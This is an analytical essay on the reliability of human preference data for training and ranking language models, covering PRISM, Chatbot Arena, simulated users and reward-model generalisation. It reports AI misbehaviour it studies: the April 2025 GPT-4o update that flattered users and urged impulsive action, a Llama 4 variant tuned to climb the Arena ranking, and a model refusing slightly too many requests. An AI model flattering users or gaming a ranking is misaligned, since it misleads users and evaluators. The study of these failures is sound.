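Two human annotators then rated 990 of the runs on the same scale. They saw the conversation, the agent's final answer, the titles and addresses of the pages it had left open, and the invented person's profile, but not the hidden instruction. Their ratings matched the simulated user's exactly 37.5% and 37.3% of the time, and were within one point 78% and 80% of the time. In a fifth of these runs the user had sent the original instruction word for word, so nothing was hidden. Li and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement may reflect different uses of the scale.

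The annotators agreed more often with an outside judge, a separate copy of GPT-5.6-terra that had not played the user, than with the simulated user. They matched the judge's ratings exactly 49% and 58% of the time. But the simulated user's ratings were better at separating success from failure. On tasks that involved taking an action, the simulated user rated a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one about 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 56% for the outside judge and 50% for guessing. On tasks that involved finding information, the simulated user's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of requirements met, compared with 0.33 for the outside judge's. Li and colleagues didn't run this test on the human annotators' ratings.

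The simulated user had an advantage because success meant satisfying an instruction it had been given as its own wish. The outside judge had also seen that instruction, but its task was to judge the agent by what the user had said and who the user was. The gap between them therefore reflects the standards they applied as well as what they knew.

Even with the full request, the simulated user often misjudged whether the agent had carried it out. On tasks that involved taking an action, it classified 56% of the failed runs as successes. That fell to 27% when it was shown what had changed on the website, and its ratings then separated success from failure 76% of the time.

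Some agents were marked as failing when they had done what the user asked. In one task, a cautious retiree wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. Two agents prepared the offer and stopped, and the checker failed both because neither had sent it. The simulated user rated one of them 5 and the other 2, so its ratings are a noisy standard even for very similar results.

Missing information explains only part of the drop in performance. Of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same agent had with the original instruction, 17% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user had said but still got something wrong. Missing requirements mattered more for the simulated older users (23%) than for the simulated experts (6%).

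### Invented needs and real ones

Neither experiment shows what real prompt writers wanted, because one model generated the dairy-free baker and another simulated the cautious retiree. The experiments show that missing facts can change which answer is better, but not how often this happens for real users. If almost everyone who asks for help with a pumpkin pie eats dairy, labellers who overlook dairy-free diets will rarely be wrong.

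For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with a model about tasks they chose, and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. One participant's request for help preparing for a trip looked routine, but the notes showed that the participant was an anxious, inexperienced traveller going to a conference. The participant found the model's checklist generic, but did not say so in the next message.

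The participants' messages scored 3.22 for how well they conveyed the reasons behind them, on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). Three leading models of early 2026 tried to infer those reasons from the conversation, and their guesses scored 2.93 on a similar scale. The private notes showed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages showed only 450.

A language model did the scoring, and Jin and colleagues didn't ask people to guess the reasons, so we don't know whether labellers would do better. Having to write notes may also have made participants think harder about what they wanted. Still, these are real gaps between what people typed and what they had in mind, which invented contexts can't provide.

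### One answer for many writers

A developer might reply that the model doesn't have the missing facts either. It should give an answer that works for the whole range of people who might have typed the prompt, and a labeller with the same limited information is well placed to judge that. On this view, the labeller who chose the classic pie recipe made no mistake. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* likewise argues that an ambiguous instruction may have no single correct response.

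The reply is strongest when a model can cover the alternatives in a few words. Suppose answer C is the classic recipe with a few lines on dairy-free substitutes. The extra lines slightly inconvenience people who eat dairy, but they make the recipe usable for those who don't. The table gives invented scores out of ten, assuming that one writer in ten avoids dairy.

| Answer | Writers who eat dairy (90%) | Writers who avoid dairy (10%) | Average |
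|---|---|---|---|
| A: classic recipe | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| C: classic recipe with substitutes | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A labeller who weighs all the possible writers should choose C. But labellers may picture just one writer, as the search judges did when they imagined different people behind the same query. Even if labellers picture the two kinds of baker in the right proportions, nine in ten will choose A. A reward model trained on those choices will score A about 2.2 points higher than C, because the choices record how many labellers preferred each answer but not how much the answer mattered to each writer.

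When a prompt can be read in several ways, a model's repeated attempts don't reliably cover those readings. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined programming tasks with missing details. On 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically. Comparing those programs would not have revealed that the task had other readings.

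### Asking the writer a question

The model could instead ask about dairy, which would take the writer a few seconds to answer and could prevent a wasted pie, but models often don't ask. When researchers removed the person or thing that a question was about, the models in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) asked for clarification or declined to answer only 34% of the time. The research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) usually proceeded without recognising that anything was missing. When they did recognise it, they stated an assumption more often than they asked, and stating one didn't guarantee a better answer.

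Asking more questions would not necessarily help. In *LHAW* (2026), an evaluation of long tasks with missing details, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to ask for more than it needed, while Google's Gemini models tended to ask for too little. In PersonaCUABench, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. Li and colleagues also made one agent, GPT-6 Astra, ask at least one question before acting, but the share of requirements it met on the simulated users' requests hardly changed, from 43% to 42%.

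That was not a fair test of asking real people, who would at least know which year they were travelling. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' replies to questions added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask about action tasks that were already fully specified, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%, partly because the simulated user answered with new constraints.

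Ordinary preference ratings are also poorly suited to judging a clarifying question. A labeller who compares two first replies to a recipe request sees a recipe in one and a question in the other, but never sees the better recipe that the question might lead to. To judge the question fairly, the person who wrote the prompt would have to answer it and rate the recipe that follows.

Prompt writers have mixed views on being asked for missing context. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), six of ten participants preferred the version that asked for context and three preferred the ordinary one. Only one of the ten answered the chatbot's questions directly, and participants tended to value long, comprehensive answers.

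Being asked clarifying questions can also make people less critical of the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of the people two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the person needed it installed within one week.

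People who had answered the questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the answers (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39% among people who hadn't been asked. Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the answers fitted the preferences they had just given, whereas the other group received options picked at random. But people could see the fault in the list of requirements. When the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, they accepted the answer 60% of the time, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. A developer who relied on these users' satisfaction would have missed that they were checking the answers less carefully.

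## PRISM: raters from 75 countries and how stable their ratings are

InstructGPT's contractors came from two companies and rated answers to other people's prompts. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and scored the answers. The dataset records who gave each score, so other researchers have used it to check whether a reward model trained on some people's scores can predict the choices of others, and whether one person's scores are consistent.

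### Recruiting the raters and collecting their scores

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. In the UK and the US, their samples roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 smaller studies, one per country, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places. Everyone spoke English, and the overall sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

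Each participant first completed a survey about their background, including age, education, religion and country. They described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI model, and rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity.

Each participant then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something people around them disagreed on. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, and from then on the participant scored two of its answers at each turn. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would influence the scores less.

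Participants received no rules about what makes an answer good. For example, someone who asked whether coffee was good for them could give a low rating to an answer that overlooked their high blood pressure, which a third-party labeller would not have known about. But because participants were paid to chat, and the researchers steered four of the six conversations towards values or controversy, PRISM's prompts are a poor sample of everyday requests.

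### Rankings that depend on who is in the sample

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models with a method similar to Google's PageRank, so a model gains more from beating models that often win. The full ranking used 6,669 conversations. When they drew random samples of 100 people instead, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to separate.

The ranking also changed with the participants' location. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking changed with the subject of the conversation too. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in the unguided ones, and the opposite was true of Claude 2.

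Some of this movement is probably chance, because these are striking examples from many combinations of model and region, and regional samples are smaller than the whole. People in different places also wrote prompts on different subjects, but that can't explain everything. People with different backgrounds scored the answers differently even when they asked almost the same question, such as "Does God exist?"

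Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, took the model each group scored highest on average, and checked how the wider sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider sample liked less. Groups of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the whole sample than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white participants made slightly better choices for the whole sample, but worse ones for non-white participants.

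The most popular model in the US sample received the top score in 45% of the opening comparisons it appeared in. That is well above the 25% or so expected from a random pick among four answers, but in most cases the participant liked another answer more.

### Testing reward models on people they haven't seen

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used the ratings of 643 PRISM participants for training ("seen") and held back those of another 643 ("unseen"). It compared five ways of predicting which of two answers a person had scored higher. Only the last three adapt to each person.

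| Reward model | Seen people | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, not trained on PRISM | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One model trained on all seen people | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL (adapts to the person) | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL (adapts to the person) | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe (adapts to the person) | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The second row, where accuracy fell by 3 points on unseen people, is the closest match to InstructGPT's five-group test, where it fell by 2.8 points on unfamiliar labellers. The model not trained on PRISM also did 1.5 points worse on the unseen group, so those people may have been harder to predict. Training on PRISM added 5.2 points for seen people and 3.7 for unseen people, which suggests that about 70% of what the model learned from its raters applied to others.

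The 3-point gap in PRISM can come from differences in prompts as well as in taste. New people bring new subjects and ways of asking, whereas a seen person's test conversations may resemble those in the training data.

PAL's 12-point drop is a clearer case of learning about particular people. PAL represents each person as a point in a space of preferences and favours answers close to that point. This worked well for people in the training data, but for new people PAL was barely better than the model that had never seen PRISM.

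LoRe had no gap. It learns several reward functions that everyone shares, and gives each person their own weights for combining them:

reward for one person = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

One function might favour detail and another a friendly tone. For a new person, LoRe keeps the functions and estimates only the weights, using about four of that person's comparisons. Its "unseen" people had therefore supplied some ratings, unlike the held-out labellers in OpenAI's tests. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "unseen users" in the same way. LoRe's result suggests that a developer can quickly adapt a reward model to new people, but not that the model can predict the preferences of people who have supplied no ratings. A ten-point gain over the shared model is also large for four comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

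Bose and colleagues ran the same comparison on 40 of the workers who had rated Reddit summaries for OpenAI, 20 seen and 20 unseen. The shared model scored 60.0% on both groups. With more training data, it scored 63.2% on seen workers and 64.3% on unseen workers. The similar scores aren't surprising, because OpenAI had trained the workers to apply its researchers' standard. Similar accuracy on seen and unseen labellers can therefore result from a developer training them to judge alike.

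In a separate experiment in *PEBS* with a larger training group, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on data from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others, who supplied no examples. The model was right 64.0% of the time. Raj also reports 68.3% on comparisons from nearly all participants, but most of them were in the training group and the model may have trained on some of the same comparisons, so the difference probably overstates how much worse the model does on new people.

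*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark that keeps 723 of the 1,500 PRISM participants, selected because their data best suited personalisation. Methods that adapt to individuals may look more useful on this benchmark than they would across all participants.

Accurately predicting the choices of unseen PRISM participants is better evidence about user intent than doing the same for unseen contractors, because the PRISM participants wrote the prompts. But a model that is 61% or 64% accurate still gets more than a third of their choices wrong. Either people want different things, or their scores are too erratic to predict.

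### Generous raters and strict ones

Part of the variation in PRISM comes from how people use the slider. *PEARL* (2026) reports that people's average scores for the same model varied with a standard deviation of more than 13 points, even for the model they agreed on most. This spread may overstate how much people disagree, because participants wrote different prompts and so scored different answers. A typical participant also saw fewer than two opening answers from each model they rated.

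Raj separated slider habits from opinions about answers by modelling each score as:

score = a × reward + b + error

Here a is how strongly a person's scores respond to a better answer, and b is how generous the person is overall. With the same a and b for everyone, the predictions had a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points. The error fell to 23.3 when each person had their own values, which Raj pulled towards the average for people with few ratings. Most of the improvement came from b alone. The improvement was nearly as large when Raj fitted the values to people's earlier scores and tested them on later ones, so a person's generosity was fairly stable within the study.

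How generously a person scores doesn't affect which answer they prefer. Someone who scores two answers 40 and 30 prefers the same answer as someone who scores them 90 and 80. As expected, Raj's adjustment didn't change how accurately choices were predicted.

The remaining error of 23 points is large enough that averages of two scores would differ by about 16 points from person to person, even if everyone had the same opinion of a model and used the slider in the same way. The spread in *PEARL* could therefore arise without any lasting disagreement between raters.

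### Four kinds of response

Kirk and colleagues warned that using a slider takes more thought than picking a winner and adds noise to each person's scores. They also found that the values people stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argued that some ratings don't express a preference at all.

They divide ratings into four kinds, drawing on research into opinion surveys, where people often answer questions they have no view on. To illustrate the four kinds, they found 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt, and sorted these cases by hand.

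| Kind of response | What the rater is doing | Example and scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Giving a score without having an opinion | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the answer or the task | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
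| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

A developer should give little or no weight to non-attitudes, which are ratings from people who have no real opinion. If raters form their preferences while answering, the developer should ask better questions, and if they misread the task, it should fix the task. It has reason to consider serving people differently only when their genuine preferences differ.

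These counts don't show how common each kind is, because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent scores. They also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each answer, and treated every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude. But raters could have had reasons for scoring greetings differently. They may have found the first reply to "Hello" pleasant and the third tedious. PRISM also showed opening answers in groups, so a rater might reasonably give a greeting a lower score when it appeared next to a better one.

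PRISM also leaves unclear how often participants contradicted themselves. The main text reports that scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%). An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports differences that large in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). The larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

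### Similar prompts and prompts on the same theme

The second collection Ghafouri and colleagues used was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the US rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. *PluriHarms* acknowledges that third-party ratings of prompts like these don't fully capture harm in real conversations.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts and found differences of at least 15 points in 36% of cases. But the researchers say four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, while the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The average rating was 28 for the first prompt and 51 for the second. The 36% includes people who rated the second prompt much higher, as the researchers thought they should.

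The other three pairs are better evidence because each contains essentially the same request in different words. In these pairs, 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a very similar request that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, people rated the version about ignoring alarms 15 points higher, so the wording moved many of them in the same direction.

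Three pairs are too few to show which raters are unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / variance expected from the same number of the person's ratings picked at random

A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings within the theme varied as much as a random selection of their ratings. Most people's average ratio was below 1. People below the median ratio rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than those above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

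The ratio can make careful judgement look like inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains three requests for methods of self-harm and two for advice on supporting a friend who self-harms. Ana rates the first three 90 and the other two 10, while Ben rates anything that mentions self-harm 90. Across the whole collection, each gives 90 to half the prompts and 10 to the other half. Ana's ratio is 1.2, which is worse than random, even if she would give the same ratings tomorrow. Ben's is 0, although he has missed the difference between the requests.

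Ben also rates the theme as more harmful than Ana does. In a collection with many people like these two, consistent raters would be stricter, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, even if nobody changed their mind. Many of the themes in their study may have been more uniform than this example. One way to find out is to check whether people with high ratios also contradict themselves on the three equivalent pairs.

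Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They removed the half of the raters with the highest ratios, repeatedly drew five people from the rest, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. If this procedure removes careful raters like Ana, the new verdicts are cruder than the ones they replace.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the appendix, verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The headline figure of 18.7% could be 17 of 91 prompts, or both counts combined, 28 of 150. If it is the combined count, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts near the cutoff, so isolating the effect of inconsistency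 would require that comparison.

The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but not which verdict is right. Removing unreliable raters makes sense if they are there to provide evidence, in Coyne's terms. It is harder to justify if they have authority to decide, because the people removed were mostly the more permissive ones.

### The same comparison three days later

A simpler test is to ask people the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten people in October 2026. When asked again three days later, they chose the same side for 34 of their 46 strong preferences (73.9%) and 17 of their 29 slight ones (58.6%).

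Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and 41% to 74% for slight ones, so the difference could be due to chance. Only ten people took part, so one or two erratic participants could also have lowered both figures.

These people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to guess what the writer wanted. They still changed their minds in about a third of cases. Some may have had good reasons, since a person's needs can change in three days.

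The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 comparisons. It predicted 72.8% of these correctly for people outside its training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. The 72.8% figure doesn't measure accuracy on the slight preferences they left out, which could be common when two models are both good.

### What one person's changes say about disagreement between people

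Two labellers may disagree because they want different things, but also because a person's choice can change when they repeat the same comparison. This inconsistency has to be subtracted before measuring how much preferences differ between labellers.

Suppose that everyone has a settled choice for each pair of answers but sometimes reports the other one by mistake. Let R be how often a person repeats a choice, A how often two people agree, and s the share of pairs on which their settled choices match. Where their settled choices match, two people agree as often as one person repeats a choice, which is R. Where their settled choices differ, they agree only if exactly one of them makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − R. So:

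A = sR + (1 − s)(1 − R)

s = (A + R − 1) / (2R − 1)

The table applies this to two people who agree on 60% of pairs.

| How often each person repeats a choice | Pairs on which they really want different answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 68% | 22% |
| 60% | 0% |

The third row uses the overall repeat rate from the ten-person test. At that rate, nearly half of the apparent disagreement would come from people's own inconsistency. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, so it gives only a rough estimate.

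InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each would have repeated their own choices 90% of the time, then any two labellers had different preferences on about 22% of the pairs of answers. More ratings of those pairs would show only which answer most labellers preferred, and the developer would still have to decide what to do for the minority. If each would have repeated their own choices only 72.6% of the time, their preferences may not have differed at all, in which case more ratings of each pair would reveal the answer that everyone prefers.

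By the same reasoning, if PRISM participants repeated their choices 68% of the time, a reward model could agree with them at most about 80% of the time. LoRe's 71% would then be about 9 points below the maximum rather than 29. A gap of 3 points between seen and unseen people would correspond to a gap of about 5 points in predicting their settled choices.

Developers can measure repeat rates fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is too few to judge an individual on simple choices between two answers. Someone who makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeats could have a true rate from about 50% to 85%. Pooling the repeats across all labellers would give a much more precise figure for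 R.

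## Prompt writers as raters: Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT's feedback buttons

PRISM's participants rated answers to their own prompts for a research study. Anthropic had already trained a model on ratings of this kind. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task, read two answers, chose the "more helpful and honest" one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one.

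### Workers who invent their own requests

These workers didn't have to guess what the writer meant, but they were paid to think of requests and often had no use for the answers. Someone paid to ask for a dinner recipe may never cook it. Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers with links that didn't work. A person who needed the web page would have clicked the link and found that it was broken.

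Anthropic let workers decide what counted as helpful, and chose which ones to keep by how well they wrote, not by whether they agreed with its researchers. When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's summarisation labellers had agreed with its researchers 77% of the time on the set of summaries that the researchers had labelled most. If chance agreement is 50%, 63% gives a kappa of 0.26. (Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the 63% as agreement among the annotators, but it compares annotators with researchers.)

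Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, which it would be if the workers' job was to reproduce the researchers' judgement. But the workers knew what they had asked for and why, so the researchers may have misread the request in some of these disagreements. In others, the worker may have chosen carelessly. The 63% agreement rate doesn't show how often each happened.

Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because a model trained on many people's choices averages out their individual quirks. Averaging removes careless mistakes, but also wishes that only one writer had. The average also came from a small group, since about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data early in the project.

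### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena bring their own requests and get free access to the models but no pay. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting or vote immediately for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and discards conversations that mention them, so a model's reputation shouldn't affect the result.

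By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, an average of fewer than three each. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the total later passed 3 million. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least two-thirds of votes were based on a single reply from each model.

The site can't simply rank models by win rate, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula instead, as reward models do, but gives a score to each model rather than to each answer:

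P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and if B beats C 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1. A should then beat C at odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. The site finds the scores that best fit all the votes. It shows some pairs of models more often than others to settle uncertain comparisons sooner, and it weights each vote to cancel out this imbalance.

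Chatbot Arena ranks a model by counting the models whose whole margin of error lies above its own, then adding one. Several models can therefore share first place. Differences at the top can also be small. On the Elo scale, a chess rating system that the site used in its early rankings, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means winning 51%.

Chiang and colleagues also look for people who vote mechanically, by testing whether someone's votes differ too much from earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a trial with 25 normal users and 25 who typed things like "hi" a hundred times, the stricter setting caught 13 of the second group and wrongly flagged one normal user. This test can't detect a mistake that most voters make, because it treats their votes as the standard.

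### Checking voters against experts

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at UC Berkeley to judge some of the same answers without seeing the models' names. These experts spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. All the comparisons involved GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models. The last column of the table shows how often two people would agree by chance if each chose GPT-4-Turbo as often as they did overall and there were no ties.

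| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | People compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, since voters and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time. But much of that agreement comes from a shared preference for GPT-4-Turbo, which voters chose 76% to 81% of the time and experts 83% to 89%. Given those overall rates, voters agreed with the first expert on the Llama 2 comparisons no more often than expected by chance, and the experts agreed with each other on the GPT-3.5 comparisons barely more often than chance. The check therefore supports the ranking of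 these models much better than it supports any single vote.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is plausible, since only the experts had to check for errors. But the experts hadn't written the prompts, and a voter who wanted a quick answer may have had good reason to prefer one that an expert marked down as incomplete. Arena votes mix evidence about facts with evidence about what a population prefers. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is a sensible test for the first kind of evidence but not the second, because people's preferences can legitimately differ.

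### Correcting for length and style

By 2024, some Chatbot Arena rankings looked odd, with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that in its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini wrote in a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the ranking formula. The simplest version, which corrects only for length, is:

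P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γz)

Here z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ measures how much voters reward length. Because of the division, 20 extra tokens give a z of 0.33 when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 500 and 520. Suppose γ is 1 and two equally good models write 600 and 200 tokens. Then z is 0.5 and the longer answer should win 62% of the time. The formula attributes that advantage to length, so the two models still get the same score.

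The full version also counts headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

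Both corrections use votes the site had already collected, rather than experiments that vary only style. A longer answer may win because it shows its reasoning, which is a real improvement, but the formula would still attribute the win to length. The researchers acknowledged this and said they hoped to run randomised trials.

It's also debatable whether the ranking should be corrected for style at all. A paid labeller who prefers the longer of two answers to someone else's question may be using length as a shortcut for judging quality, but the person who asked the question may have wanted a longer answer. The corrected ranking is better for choosing a model to solve hard problems, while the uncorrected one better predicts which answer Arena visitors will like.

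### A Llama 4 version tuned for the Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and entered a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the Arena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed this was the model they could download, but the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

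LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, responded that Meta should have made clearer that the version of Llama 4 on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reports that in these battles Llama 4 consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena scored the public version, it lost to several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News.

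Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta had described it as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena later changed its rules.

The Arena's voters were new people with new prompts, so the experimental model had passed a harder test than InstructGPT did with its held-out labellers. But the voters still came from one population, which Chiang and colleagues expected to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Such people may enjoy a lively reply more than someone drafting a contract does. A developer can tune a model to a population's tastes without training on data from the particular people who vote.

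The dispute shows how far a developer can move a model up the ranking by tuning it for chat, and that one version's rank is weak evidence about another version with the same name. It doesn't show how other people would have judged the two versions, because the same population rated both. Perhaps most users would also have liked the livelier one.

Developers can also gain from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises undisclosed private testing, in which a developer tries several versions before deciding which to publish. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

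Similar comparisons now cover specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data-science reports, and Copilot Arena runs inside programmers' code editors. Voters' standards have also risen over time, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies using fixed versions of models that visitors had judged over many months. If standards rise equally for all models, the ranking stays the same, but more people should press "both are bad".

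### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and ChatGPT sometimes asks which of two answers they prefer. They use the product for their own purposes, so their ratings reflect real user intent more closely than those of paid workers.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

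OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 2.0 and a flattering one 1.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 1.0. On the main signal alone, the candid answer leads by 0.5. When OpenAI adds the two signals, the flattering answer leads by 2.5 to 2.2, even though the main signal's reward for candour hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning can then turn that small lead into a consistent habit.

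OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In its A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results with the old one, people seemed to like the update, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

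The A/B test was a held-out test judged by prompt writers, a kind of test OpenAI never ran for InstructGPT. It didn't reveal the problem because training and testing relied on the same kind of approval. If users like flattery when they first read it, a model trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will flatter, and new users will rate it highly too. John Schulman's worry that prompt writers may reward a model for agreeing with them was justified. In this case, people who hadn't written the prompts noticed a problem that the users' ratings didn't reveal.

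By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

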